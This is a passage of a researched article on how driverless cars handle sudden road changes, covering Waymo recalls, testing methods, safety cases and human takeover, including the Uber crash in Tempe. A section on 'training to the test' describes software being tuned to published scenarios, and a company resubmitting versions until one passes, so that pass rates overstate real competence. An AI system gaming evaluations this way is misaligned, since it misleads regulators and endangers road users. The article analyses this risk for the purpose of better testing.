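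On the same day, Waymo used weather restrictions and altered maps to keep its cars off fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA recorded in May that the final remedy was still under development. The restrictions narrow the operational design domain but do not make the car better at judging water. They depend on forecasts and on knowing which streets flood, so a car could still encounter floodwater from a blocked drain on an unlisted street.

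The school-bus case began with a software change. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a separate feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not conflict in practice with stopping for school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

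After that change, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the extended arm. The company linked 12 police citations to the fault but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, it installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

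This failure is harder to anticipate than one caused by a missing rule. Both rules were sensible, and the priority feature was already in the cars. A change to the prediction step altered which rule governed the car's movement, so engineers who tested only whether predictions had become more accurate might have missed the problem.

Later events raised doubts about three of Waymo's first fixes. The table's flood information comes from CBS News, and its school bus information comes from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

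| Problem | First fix | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | New software, November 2025 | Federal investigators opened a query a year later, and most of the violations came after the fix |
| Flooded fast roads | Weather and map restrictions, April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
| Freeway roadworks | New software, June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |

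The later violations do not prove that each original fault returned, because several different errors can make a car pass a bus and the November software may have removed only one. Which error remains makes little difference to a parent at the bus stop, so the public needs evidence that the dangerous behaviour has stopped, as well as that engineers have corrected one cause.

### Smoke, police officers and cordons

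Smoke, the reason for Zoox's July recall, is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on where it is and what surrounds it. A car must be able to drive through exhaust vapour on a cold morning, but it should stay out of a smoky street where a fire engine is parked at the kerb, even if the road underneath is clear. Better smoke detection therefore solves only part of the problem, since the planner also has to use the surrounding evidence.

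Driverless cars also need to remember police hand signals. Before a collision on 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a police officer's signal. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports, citing the recall filing, that crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

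A crash report released by NHTSA (2026), with the date partly removed, probably describes the same event. According to the report, the collision happened in Austin, the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, and there was property damage but no injuries. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site that favours sensational headlines, but The Straits Times also reports that something temporarily obstructed the officer after the car followed the officer's directions.

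An order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it or clearly leaves. The car therefore has to keep track of the order after the officer disappears from view, as it would keep track of a pedestrian hidden by a van. It also has to detect when the order has ended, or it could wait at the junction long after the police have gone. Waymo finished installing an update for manual traffic control at intersections on 6 November, six months after the crash. The traffic break on Interstate 280 happened the same day, but on a freeway, so that incident does not show that the update failed.

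At a larger police scene, a car may have to infer a boundary that nobody has marked. SlashGear mentions a Waymo that drove through the middle of a police standoff, and notes reports from around that time that the company had made its cars more assertive. A more assertive car puts more weight on avoiding delay, so it could be less likely to wait when a scene is unclear. The timing alone does not show that the change caused the incident.

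Under rules California adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that cars already inside must leave and others must stay out until the incident ends. This gives the cars clearer instructions, but only after an official has defined the area and the company has passed the order to its cars, and the first car may reach a fire before then.

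### A power cut in San Francisco and a stalled fleet in Wuhan

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Drivers at a dark signal have to treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns with other traffic. Waymo said its cars were built to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

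A remote-assistance centre with ample staff on an ordinary day can quickly fall behind. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote assistants, each of whom answers one request a minute. At the rate Hubbard reported for California, one request every 206 miles, cars averaging 10 mph would send about 50 requests an hour, and the staff could answer 600. If a power cut then makes each moving car ask for help every 15 minutes, the queue grows until only 150 cars are moving, because 150 cars sending four requests an hour produce the 600 that the staff can answer. The other 850 cars wait an average of 85 minutes each.

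These figures are invented, but they show why the average number of remote requests is a poor guide to demand in an emergency. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 700 cars waiting. Reducing how often each car needs help would help more, provided the cars can handle the junctions alone.

In Wuhan, the sudden change was a malfunction in the system itself, which stranded at least 100 robotaxis. "Malfunction" could mean anything from a failed server to a faulty software update, so it does not identify what the operator would have had to fix. Stopping is often the right response when a single car develops a fault, but a hundred cars stopping together can block streets that passengers, other drivers and ambulances need.

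Shared faults make it much more likely that many cars will fail at once, even if the average failure rate stays the same. If 1,000 cars each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, one car fails per day on average, and the chance of 100 failing together is practically zero. If they all depend on one server that fails on one day in a thousand, the average is still one failed car per day, but all 1,000 cars stop on the day the server fails.

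The freeway incursions were similarly clustered, with 12 of the 13 on Waymo's spring list happening on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same confusing closure, so the number of incursions depends partly on how many cars arrive before someone intervenes. Sending twice as many cars past that closure could double the incursions even if the software were no worse. An advantage of shared software is that it can be updated quickly. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in two weeks in June, faster than any road authority could retrain that many human drivers.

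### People in the same conditions

Human drivers also do badly in many of these situations. In recent years, about 900 people a year have died in crashes at American roadworks, though that includes crashes in lanes that were open. The US National Weather Service warns that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Surveys of American school-bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on its recall in December 2025.

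Nobody appears to have counted how often people drive into closed freeway lanes, so the most useful comparison for the DMV's order is missing. Waymo's own rate can still be roughly estimated. If its cars kept up their summer mileage, they drove about 14.5 million miles in California during the 40 days of the autumn incidents. Eleven incidents would then be at most one every 1.3 million miles, a distance an average American driver would take about a century to cover.

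But most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets, where a freeway incursion cannot happen. If a tenth were on freeways, the rate would be one incursion every 130,000 freeway miles. Someone who drives 4,000 freeway miles a year would match that rate by entering a closed lane once every 33 years. It is plausible that many sober, attentive drivers do better than that but the average driver does not.

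The cars do better when a conflict is sudden but the right response is clear. Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes is largest at intersections, where another driver may turn across the car's path without warning. In the company's own simulations of fatal crashes, its software avoided 12 of 16 sudden conflicts. Sensors that continuously monitor all directions are well suited to detecting a vehicle entering the car's path, and the car can respond in much the same way each time, whereas a cone, a patrol car or a cloud of smoke may require opposite responses in different situations.

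Quick reactions cannot prevent every collision. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to say whether the car responded well or whether a careful driver would have avoided the child.

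## How can a car's response to sudden changes be tested in advance?

Waymo learned from incidents on public freeways that its cars might enter closed ramps and lanes. Finding such a weakness earlier is hard because testers have to stage rare and varied events, including some nobody has thought of. No single method does this well. The United Nations' proposed global rules therefore require virtual, track and real-world tests, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

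### From operating conditions to test scenarios

Testers first need to know which conditions the company intends its car to handle, known as the car's operational design domain. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives companies a common way to describe these conditions. Its British forerunner is PAS 1883, which the standards body BSI (2020) lists among its documents on system safety. Both sort conditions under three headings: scenery (roads, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks), environment (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself).

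A company then sets limits for each condition, such as a top speed or a maximum rainfall. The limits can depend on one another, since a car may cope with heavy rain at 30 mph but not at 65. They can also depend on the state of the car. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, expects a system to have several definitions of its domain and driving skills, which a developer can combine so that the car keeps operating in bad weather or with a fault. The description states what the company promises, but doesn't show whether the car can do it. An entry such as "Roadworks: included" is also too vague unless it specifies whether roadworks include a closure with a missing sign.

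Engineers turn the description into scenarios by combining conditions with an event. For a closed freeway ramp, they might vary the car's speed, the light, the rain, the spacing of the cones, how far away the first sign is visible, and how the vehicle ahead responds to the closure. With five values for each of the six, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible tests of one kind of closure, so someone has to choose which to run.

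That makes it difficult to say when a set of scenarios is complete. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which assessors could judge coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Commission acknowledges that none of these is a robust measure alone. Even a set that covers all four leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

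### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as when the car enters a closed lane. A failed steering motor falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Roadworks behind a solid barrier, which the car passes normally | A closed ramp with a fallen sign, which the car sometimes enters |
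| Unknown | An unusual colour of cone that makes no difference to the car | A software change that makes the car drive away from a stopped school bus |

When engineers know about a hazard, they can correct the software or keep the car out of situations where it arises, and then test whether this worked. They have to search for unknown hazards, and each one they find becomes a known hazard they can work on, as Waymo's school-bus fault did.

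Nobody can count unknown hazards directly, but statisticians can estimate how much of the road remains unfamiliar. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple rule for this:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all encounters.

If engineers sort 3,000 closures into kinds and find 12 kinds that occurred only once, about one in 250 future closures will be of a kind they have never seen. The estimate depends on how finely they sort, and they can't tell from it whether the new kinds are dangerous. If the estimate stays high, they have a reason to keep searching.

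### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can run the same road closure a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without putting a road worker at risk. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical way to test rare and dangerous situations, but warns that small differences in sensor noise, weather and traffic can make software perform worse on a real street than in a virtual one. Engineers can narrow this gap by feeding recordings of real roads into the simulator. But a recording contains only what happened, so if the new software brakes where the old software did not, engineers have to model how the drivers behind would have reacted.

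Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its tests with a real car. Suppose the simulated car recognises a closure from 150 metres away and the real one from 110 metres. A car braking firmly from 65 mph needs about 84 metres to stop, so the real car would have 26 metres to spare instead of 66. A simulator can model braking accurately but reproduce very poorly how floodwater looks to a camera, so engineers need to establish its credibility separately for each use.

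Britain's guidance on pilot schemes for driverless vehicles requires virtual testing to suit the purpose it is used for, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). There is not yet full agreement on how to judge this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a May 2026 workshop about using such tests more widely in vehicle approval, where participants had yet to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainty.

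### Tracks, safety drivers and small releases

A track test uses the real car, with its own sensors and brakes. Testers can lay out cones, flood a stretch of road or ask an actor to play a police officer. According to Zenzic's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* (2022), a British project on rating automated cars, physical tests give a high level of confidence and independent scrutiny. The framework adds virtual tests to cover a wider range of situations.

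At the University of Michigan's track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running its supervised driving software. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a real car can drive over without damaging them. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, five with each dummy. The researchers wanted only to show that an outsider could run such tests on a commercial car, and ten successes show little more than that. If the cases were independent and equally difficult, a car that failed a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of passing all ten.

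On public roads, a car meets roadworks that no tester designed. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that in Britain a trial has a safety driver who is ready to take control, whereas a pilot does not. Supervised driving shows how often the car meets each kind of change and how it begins to respond. It often doesn't show how the encounter would have ended, because a good safety driver takes over before the car reaches the workers. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the answer then depends on the simulator again. A company may also run a trial with its best-trained staff in the passenger seat and at the remote desk, and later operate the car without them.

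A small pilot of driverless cars tests the whole service, including the remote staff and the people who answer the fire brigade's calls. The Department for Transport attaches safety conditions to each pilot and requires an initial report on some incidents within 24 hours. A pilot can reveal common problems quickly while few cars are on the road, but it reveals little about rare ones, and a pilot that runs from May to September won't test the cars in snow. A pilot also exposes the public to any problems the earlier tests missed.

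### Making dangerous events more common

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. In accelerated testing, engineers make dangerous events much more frequent and then reweight the results to correct for this. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. In their method, Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash as

*P*(*A*) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *W*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*A* | *x*ᵢ), where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*).

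*A* is a crash, *n* is the number of simulated runs, Σ means adding up over all the runs, and *x*ᵢ is everything the other road users do in run *i*. *P*(*x*) is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. *P*(*A* | *x*ᵢ) is the chance that the run ends in a crash, which testers can record as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The more frequent the testers have made an event, the less each crash it causes counts.

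In an invented example, one driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously, but the simulator makes half of them do so. Each dangerous cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 25 crashes, all after dangerous cut-ins, the estimate is

25 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000005,

or one crash in 200,000 encounters. Without the reweighting trick, engineers would have to simulate about 5 million encounters to see 25 crashes.

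The method works less well if the car fails where nobody expected it to. Each ordinary run in this example has a weight of almost 2, so one crash in an ordinary run would raise the estimate about 400-fold. Engineers would then need many more ordinary runs to tell whether the crash reflected a serious weakness or was a freak event.

In continuous traffic, the Michigan simulator selects at each moment which vehicle to make dangerous. For every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would do it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It adds these products for each vehicle, alters the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total, and leaves the others to drive naturally. The weight for the whole run is the product of the weights at each moment.

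The simulator has to estimate the chance of a crash before the tested car's reaction is known, so it uses a model of a human driver in the car's place. This directs the test towards situations that are hard for people, which may not be the hardest ones for a car that brakes very well but mistakes smoke for a wall.

Liu and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as unbiased, which is true if the simulated traffic matches real traffic. That condition is hard to meet for sudden changes. Large collections of recordings show human drivers cutting in, but no comparable record shows how often closure signs fall over. If signs fall ten times as often as the engineers assume, the estimated risk from fallen signs will be a tenth of the true risk. An event to which the engineers assign zero probability will never appear, however long the simulator runs.

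### The Michigan assessment of October 2026

Accelerated testing is half of an assessment that Liu and colleagues designed for outside testers, who don't need to know how the software works. This half, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate and find failures that nobody had listed in advance. The other half, the Behavioural Competency Test, uses known situations to check driving skills that testers can observe, such as giving way to an ambulance. In a 2025 version of the work, Liu and colleagues called this half the Driver Licensing Test.

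To design the test for cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recordings of real traffic and described each by the gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and graded the difficulty by comparing this with how hard human drivers brake. They dropped the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hardest of the rest most densely. They ran each case three times, because the same software can behave differently from one run to the next. The car failed the competency if it collided in any run.

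A clean result is supposed to establish the skill with 95% confidence. This assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The researchers count each pass as evidence for all cases within a radius of 1 ÷ risk, so a hard case covers fewer neighbours than an easy one. The assumption is reasonable for braking, which changes smoothly with distance, but doubtful for a trained network that has to recognise a closure, because a slightly different angle of sunlight could change the network's output.

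The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, the free software that had only six of the skills, on 783 cases across 14 competencies. These are some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Cases with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Someone crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| The car turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
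| An oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Someone crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

Some of the passes involved poor driving. The software overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, which on a real road could lead the driver behind to run into the car. The assessment records overreactions separately, so a company cannot use a list of passes to hide them.

For the second test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The simulated human drivers made mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often these mistakes occurred to match local crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. Much of that agreement comes from the adjustment, so it is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic than it appears.

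The laps revealed faults that a fixed list might have missed. At one roundabout, a vehicle edging in at a particular moment made the software replan its path and then get stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who corrected it. In another case, the software stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle approaching a red light, because its prediction step did not account for traffic lights.

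However, the assessment has large gaps as evidence about sudden changes. None of the 14 competencies involves roadworks, floods or police directions, and the tests were limited to daylight and fair weather. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the tests skipped object recognition, the step at which smoke and standing water cause trouble. Testers could add scenarios and simulated sensors to the same design, as the researchers suggest, but they would have to show that the simulated smoke was realistic.

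Liu and colleagues justify focusing on ordinary driving by citing a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving first. But cars spend most of their time in ordinary conditions, so the figure does not show that they handle unusual conditions well.

### Borrowing from driving examiners

Driving examiners already assess unfamiliar drivers on ordinary roads that haven't been set up for the test. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt the examiners' framework into behavioural competencies for driverless cars. Officials will first use these to assess pilot schemes, and the Department for Transport expects them to support full authorisation later. The department's draft safety principles include obeying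 temporary restrictions at roadworks, following emergency services' instructions and recognising the car's own limits, all of which an examiner could observe.

Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, examiners watch the candidate drive and compare what they see with a uniform set of outcomes. A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, even if nobody is hurt. A car assessed the same way would fail if it drove between the cones and stopped just short of the workers.

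Dutch officials have pursued a similar idea for longer. Compact reported in 2020 that the vehicle authority RDW was working with CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests, on a driving licence for vehicles. The software would first compete with an average human driver in a virtual environment, then drive on a closed track. Pitane Blue, a transport news site, describes a final test on public roads, beginning with a very simple vehicle on a fixed route of a few kilometres. RDW later used a much more demanding standard for motorway systems, a driver good enough to train as an examiner. That standard still leaves open how to measure competent and careful driving, a question Esra van Dam, a scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, raised in TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024).

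A driverless car needs to be tested with the marking scheme that driving examiners use, because they have long experience of marking faults consistently, but it needs far more tests than a person does. A British driving test includes roughly 40 minutes on the road, which is enough only because a person who understands one row of cones will usually understand the next, and nobody can assume this of software.

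### What 3,000 clean encounters would prove

How many more depends on the rate that testers want to rule out. Take the claim that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the work zones it meets. As with fatal crashes, the chance of a clean record at exactly this rate must be no more than 5%. For *n* independent encounters, that gives

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The car therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. Even a car that enters only one zone in 10,000 has a 26% chance of entering at least one in 3,000 encounters.

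A fleet can collect 3,000 encounters quickly, but they may not be independent. If 100 cars with the same software pass each of 30 closures, they will tend to make the same decision at each one. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for such clusters:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of cars at each closure and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here *n* is 3,000 and *m* is 100.

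| How alike the cars' results are (ρ) | Effective number of encounters | Incursion rate that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 275 | About 1 in 90 |
| 0.5 | 59 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 30 | About 1 in 10 |

If all the cars at a closure always do the same thing, the other 99 cars add no information, and the total of 3,000 amounts to 30 tests. A company should therefore report how many different closures its cars met, how varied they were and which software version was driving. Repeated passes are still useful for checking whether the software is consistent at that closure, but they don't show how it handles others.

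A true rate of one in 1,000 would also mean an average of four incursions a day, or 1,460 a year, if 4,000 cars each met one work zone a day. The incursions might come in clusters. If 100 cars met each closure and all of them failed at one closure in 1,000, the fleet would go weeks without an incursion and then have 100 at one place, unless someone intervened. To demonstrate fewer than one incursion a year across this fleet, the company would need about 4.4 million independent encounters without an incursion.

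No company can gather that many before it opens a service. Advance tests can rule out a car that handles roadworks badly, but they can't establish that incursions will be very rare across a large fleet. The company also has to limit the harm from the incursions that still happen, by making the car slow down when its confidence is low and by warning the rest of the fleet after the first mistake.

### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

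A car might avoid some hazards it was never trained on if it could detect unfamiliar scenes. One technique measures how far the network's internal description of a scene lies from those of its training scenes. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Either way, engineers choose a threshold above which the car slows down, signals for help or stops.

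Frequent false alarms can make a detector of unfamiliar scenes hard to use. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 contains a truly unfamiliar scene, and the detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. A million minutes of driving would then produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Each car would have a false alarm about every hour and 40 minutes of driving. If the car stops each time, it creates a new hazard, and if it asks for help, the remote staff may face a queue like the one during San Francisco's power cut. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards, as it does for braking.

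Engineers can test a detector by removing one kind of scene from the training data, such as every flooded road, and then checking whether the detector flags it. This shows how it responds to something new to the network but familiar to the engineers. Some hazards may not look new. On a closed ramp, the road, cones and sign are all ordinary, and only their arrangement means that the car must stay out. The car must also respond correctly to what it detects, which a Waymo failed to do when it drove into floodwater in April 2026.

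### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the software version tested. Waymo's school-bus fault shows why a company cannot retest only the part it meant to change. After an update, engineers can rerun every stored scenario in simulation overnight, including those the old version passed. They can then repeat a smaller set on a track and send the software to a few cars before the rest.

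They can also run the new version silently in cars that the old version is still driving. In the invented fleet above, this would produce 4,000 work-zone encounters a day. But if 100 cars passed each closure, those encounters would cover only 40 closures, so collecting 3,000 different ones would take at least 75 days. A silent test can show that the new version would have chosen to enter a closed lane, but not what would have happened next. For an urgent correction, 75 days may be too long, and the company may have to release it with less evidence while restricting where the cars can go.

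Compact's *Self-driving vehicles* (2020) describes it as almost impossible for an authority such as RDW to monitor every software update for every model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Nations drafting group still lists system updates and the related thresholds as future work. An authority could reasonably concentrate on checking the company's retesting, for example by planting a known fault in a test version and seeing whether the company finds it.

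### How the results enter a safety case

A safety case uses this evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, along with the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Rules increasingly require a safety case. Part of the argument that a car can safely deal with freeway roadworks might run as follows.

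| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the closures on these freeways | Comparison with the road authority's records | Emergency repairs are missing from the records |
| The car recognises closures | Clean results at 3,000 different closures that engineers kept out of training | The closures came from one city with unusually tidy signs |
| It stops safely if it enters one by mistake | Simulations, with a sample repeated on a track | The simulator lets the car see workers too early |
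| It responds safely to unfamiliar scenes | Tests with scenes withheld from training, and the false-alarm rate | The dangerous scene looks ordinary |
| The company limits repeated failures | Drills in which staff withdraw the fleet from a road | Many cars arrive before the first alert |

The last column is the most useful to a reviewer, because the company writes the safety case and has a strong incentive to find it persuasive. A reviewer who sees that three claims depend on the same simulator can check that simulator first. Draft United Nations guidance would let assessors choose confirmatory tests based on the company's claims and run them inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal). Tests at the edge matter most for sudden changes, because conditions on a road can move outside the domain while the car is driving on it.

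### Training to the test

If a company can study a test in advance, it can train its software on the published scenarios until the car passes, whether or not the car improves at anything else. Preparing for a test is legitimate and can improve driving, as it does when learners practise roundabouts because the driving test includes them. But a network may learn details of the test, such as the look of one supplier's cones, instead of the skill. The pass rate will then exaggerate how well the car does elsewhere.

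Repeated attempts make a pass less reliable, even without special training for the test. A car that enters exactly one work zone in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 without entering any. If the company submits ten versions that are no better, and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A regulator therefore needs to know about every attempt, including those made in private.

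In the Michigan assessment, the other vehicles' behavior varies randomly from lap to lap, which Liu and colleagues say reduces the risk of gaming. Some risk remains because their simulator is open-source, and a company could train its software there for millions of laps. Even with every lap different, the software could learn how simulated drivers differ from real ones. Secret scenarios are harder to exploit, but companies that fail them often enough could work out what they contain.

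The objection rules out a fixed, public list of tests as the only evidence. It applies much less to tests at road closures set up after the company submitted its software. Road authorities set up new closures every night, so an examiner could choose several at short notice and send the car past them with a safety driver aboard. A few dozen such drives would not prove a rate of one in 1,000, but they could show whether a car that had passed 3,000 prepared tests did nearly as well on a road its makers had not seen.

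## Who takes over and who answers when the car cannot cope?

A car that has passed its tests will still meet situations it cannot handle, and the usual safeguard is a person ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used examples from chemical plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why this safeguard is weak. She argued that designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

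Manual skill fades without use, so a person who has watched a machine for months may be a beginner again on the day it fails, when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a driver who looks up from a film may have only a few seconds.

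Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch effectively for only about half an hour when little happened. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it stops working. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

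Most drivers today still drive ordinary cars every week, so their skills have not faded much. But Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Driverless cars could have the same problem.

Bainbridge's remedy depends on how easily a process can stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so somebody or something must stabilise it. A car on a quiet street is close to the first case, but one in the fast lane of a freeway is more like the aircraft, which is one reason the minimal risk condition is harder to design for freeways. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers could not provide one and the consequences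 of failure were unacceptable.

### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control, in which time a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects the time they were allowed rather than how fast they could respond.

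Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, and having their eyes closed added 1.19. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice. It also means experiments with repeated trials make drivers look quicker than they would be after months without a request to take over.

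These averages overstate drivers' performance for other reasons too. Studies left out people who never responded, and almost all of them used simulators, where nobody can be hurt. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot establish how much warning is safe, because crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

Suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If a country's cars made 10,000 takeover requests a day, drivers would need more than 7 seconds to respond to about 100 of them and more than 10 seconds for about ten. The United Nations' Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, so the car should already be slowing down under its own control when a late driver responds.

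A longer warning also has drawbacks, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. For this reason, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, favours a warning that varies with the situation, equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The review found recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments it compares, the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time.

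But one driver's response is hard to predict when researchers disagree even about the effect of traffic. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead links heavier traffic with shorter times. Drivers in heavy traffic may need longer to look around, but they may also feel more pressure to act.

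A car can give a warning only if it detects that it is in difficulty. Waymo's cars entered closed ramps partly because they did not detect the closures, and a car that misses a closure has nothing to trigger a request for help. A driver could prevent that kind of mistake only by watching the road the whole time.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber gave an employee this job in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, at night, on a route that Uber's fleet had covered some 50,000 times. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

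| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives towards the crash site | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object about 107 metres ahead | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | Is about to hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

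The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because its software often raised false alarms, and because the operator could use that second to take control. After that second, even the strongest braking the system allowed could not prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake at full strength if doing so would only reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. With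 Volvo's standard system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test on a closed track also found that the car could stop in time or slow down greatly.

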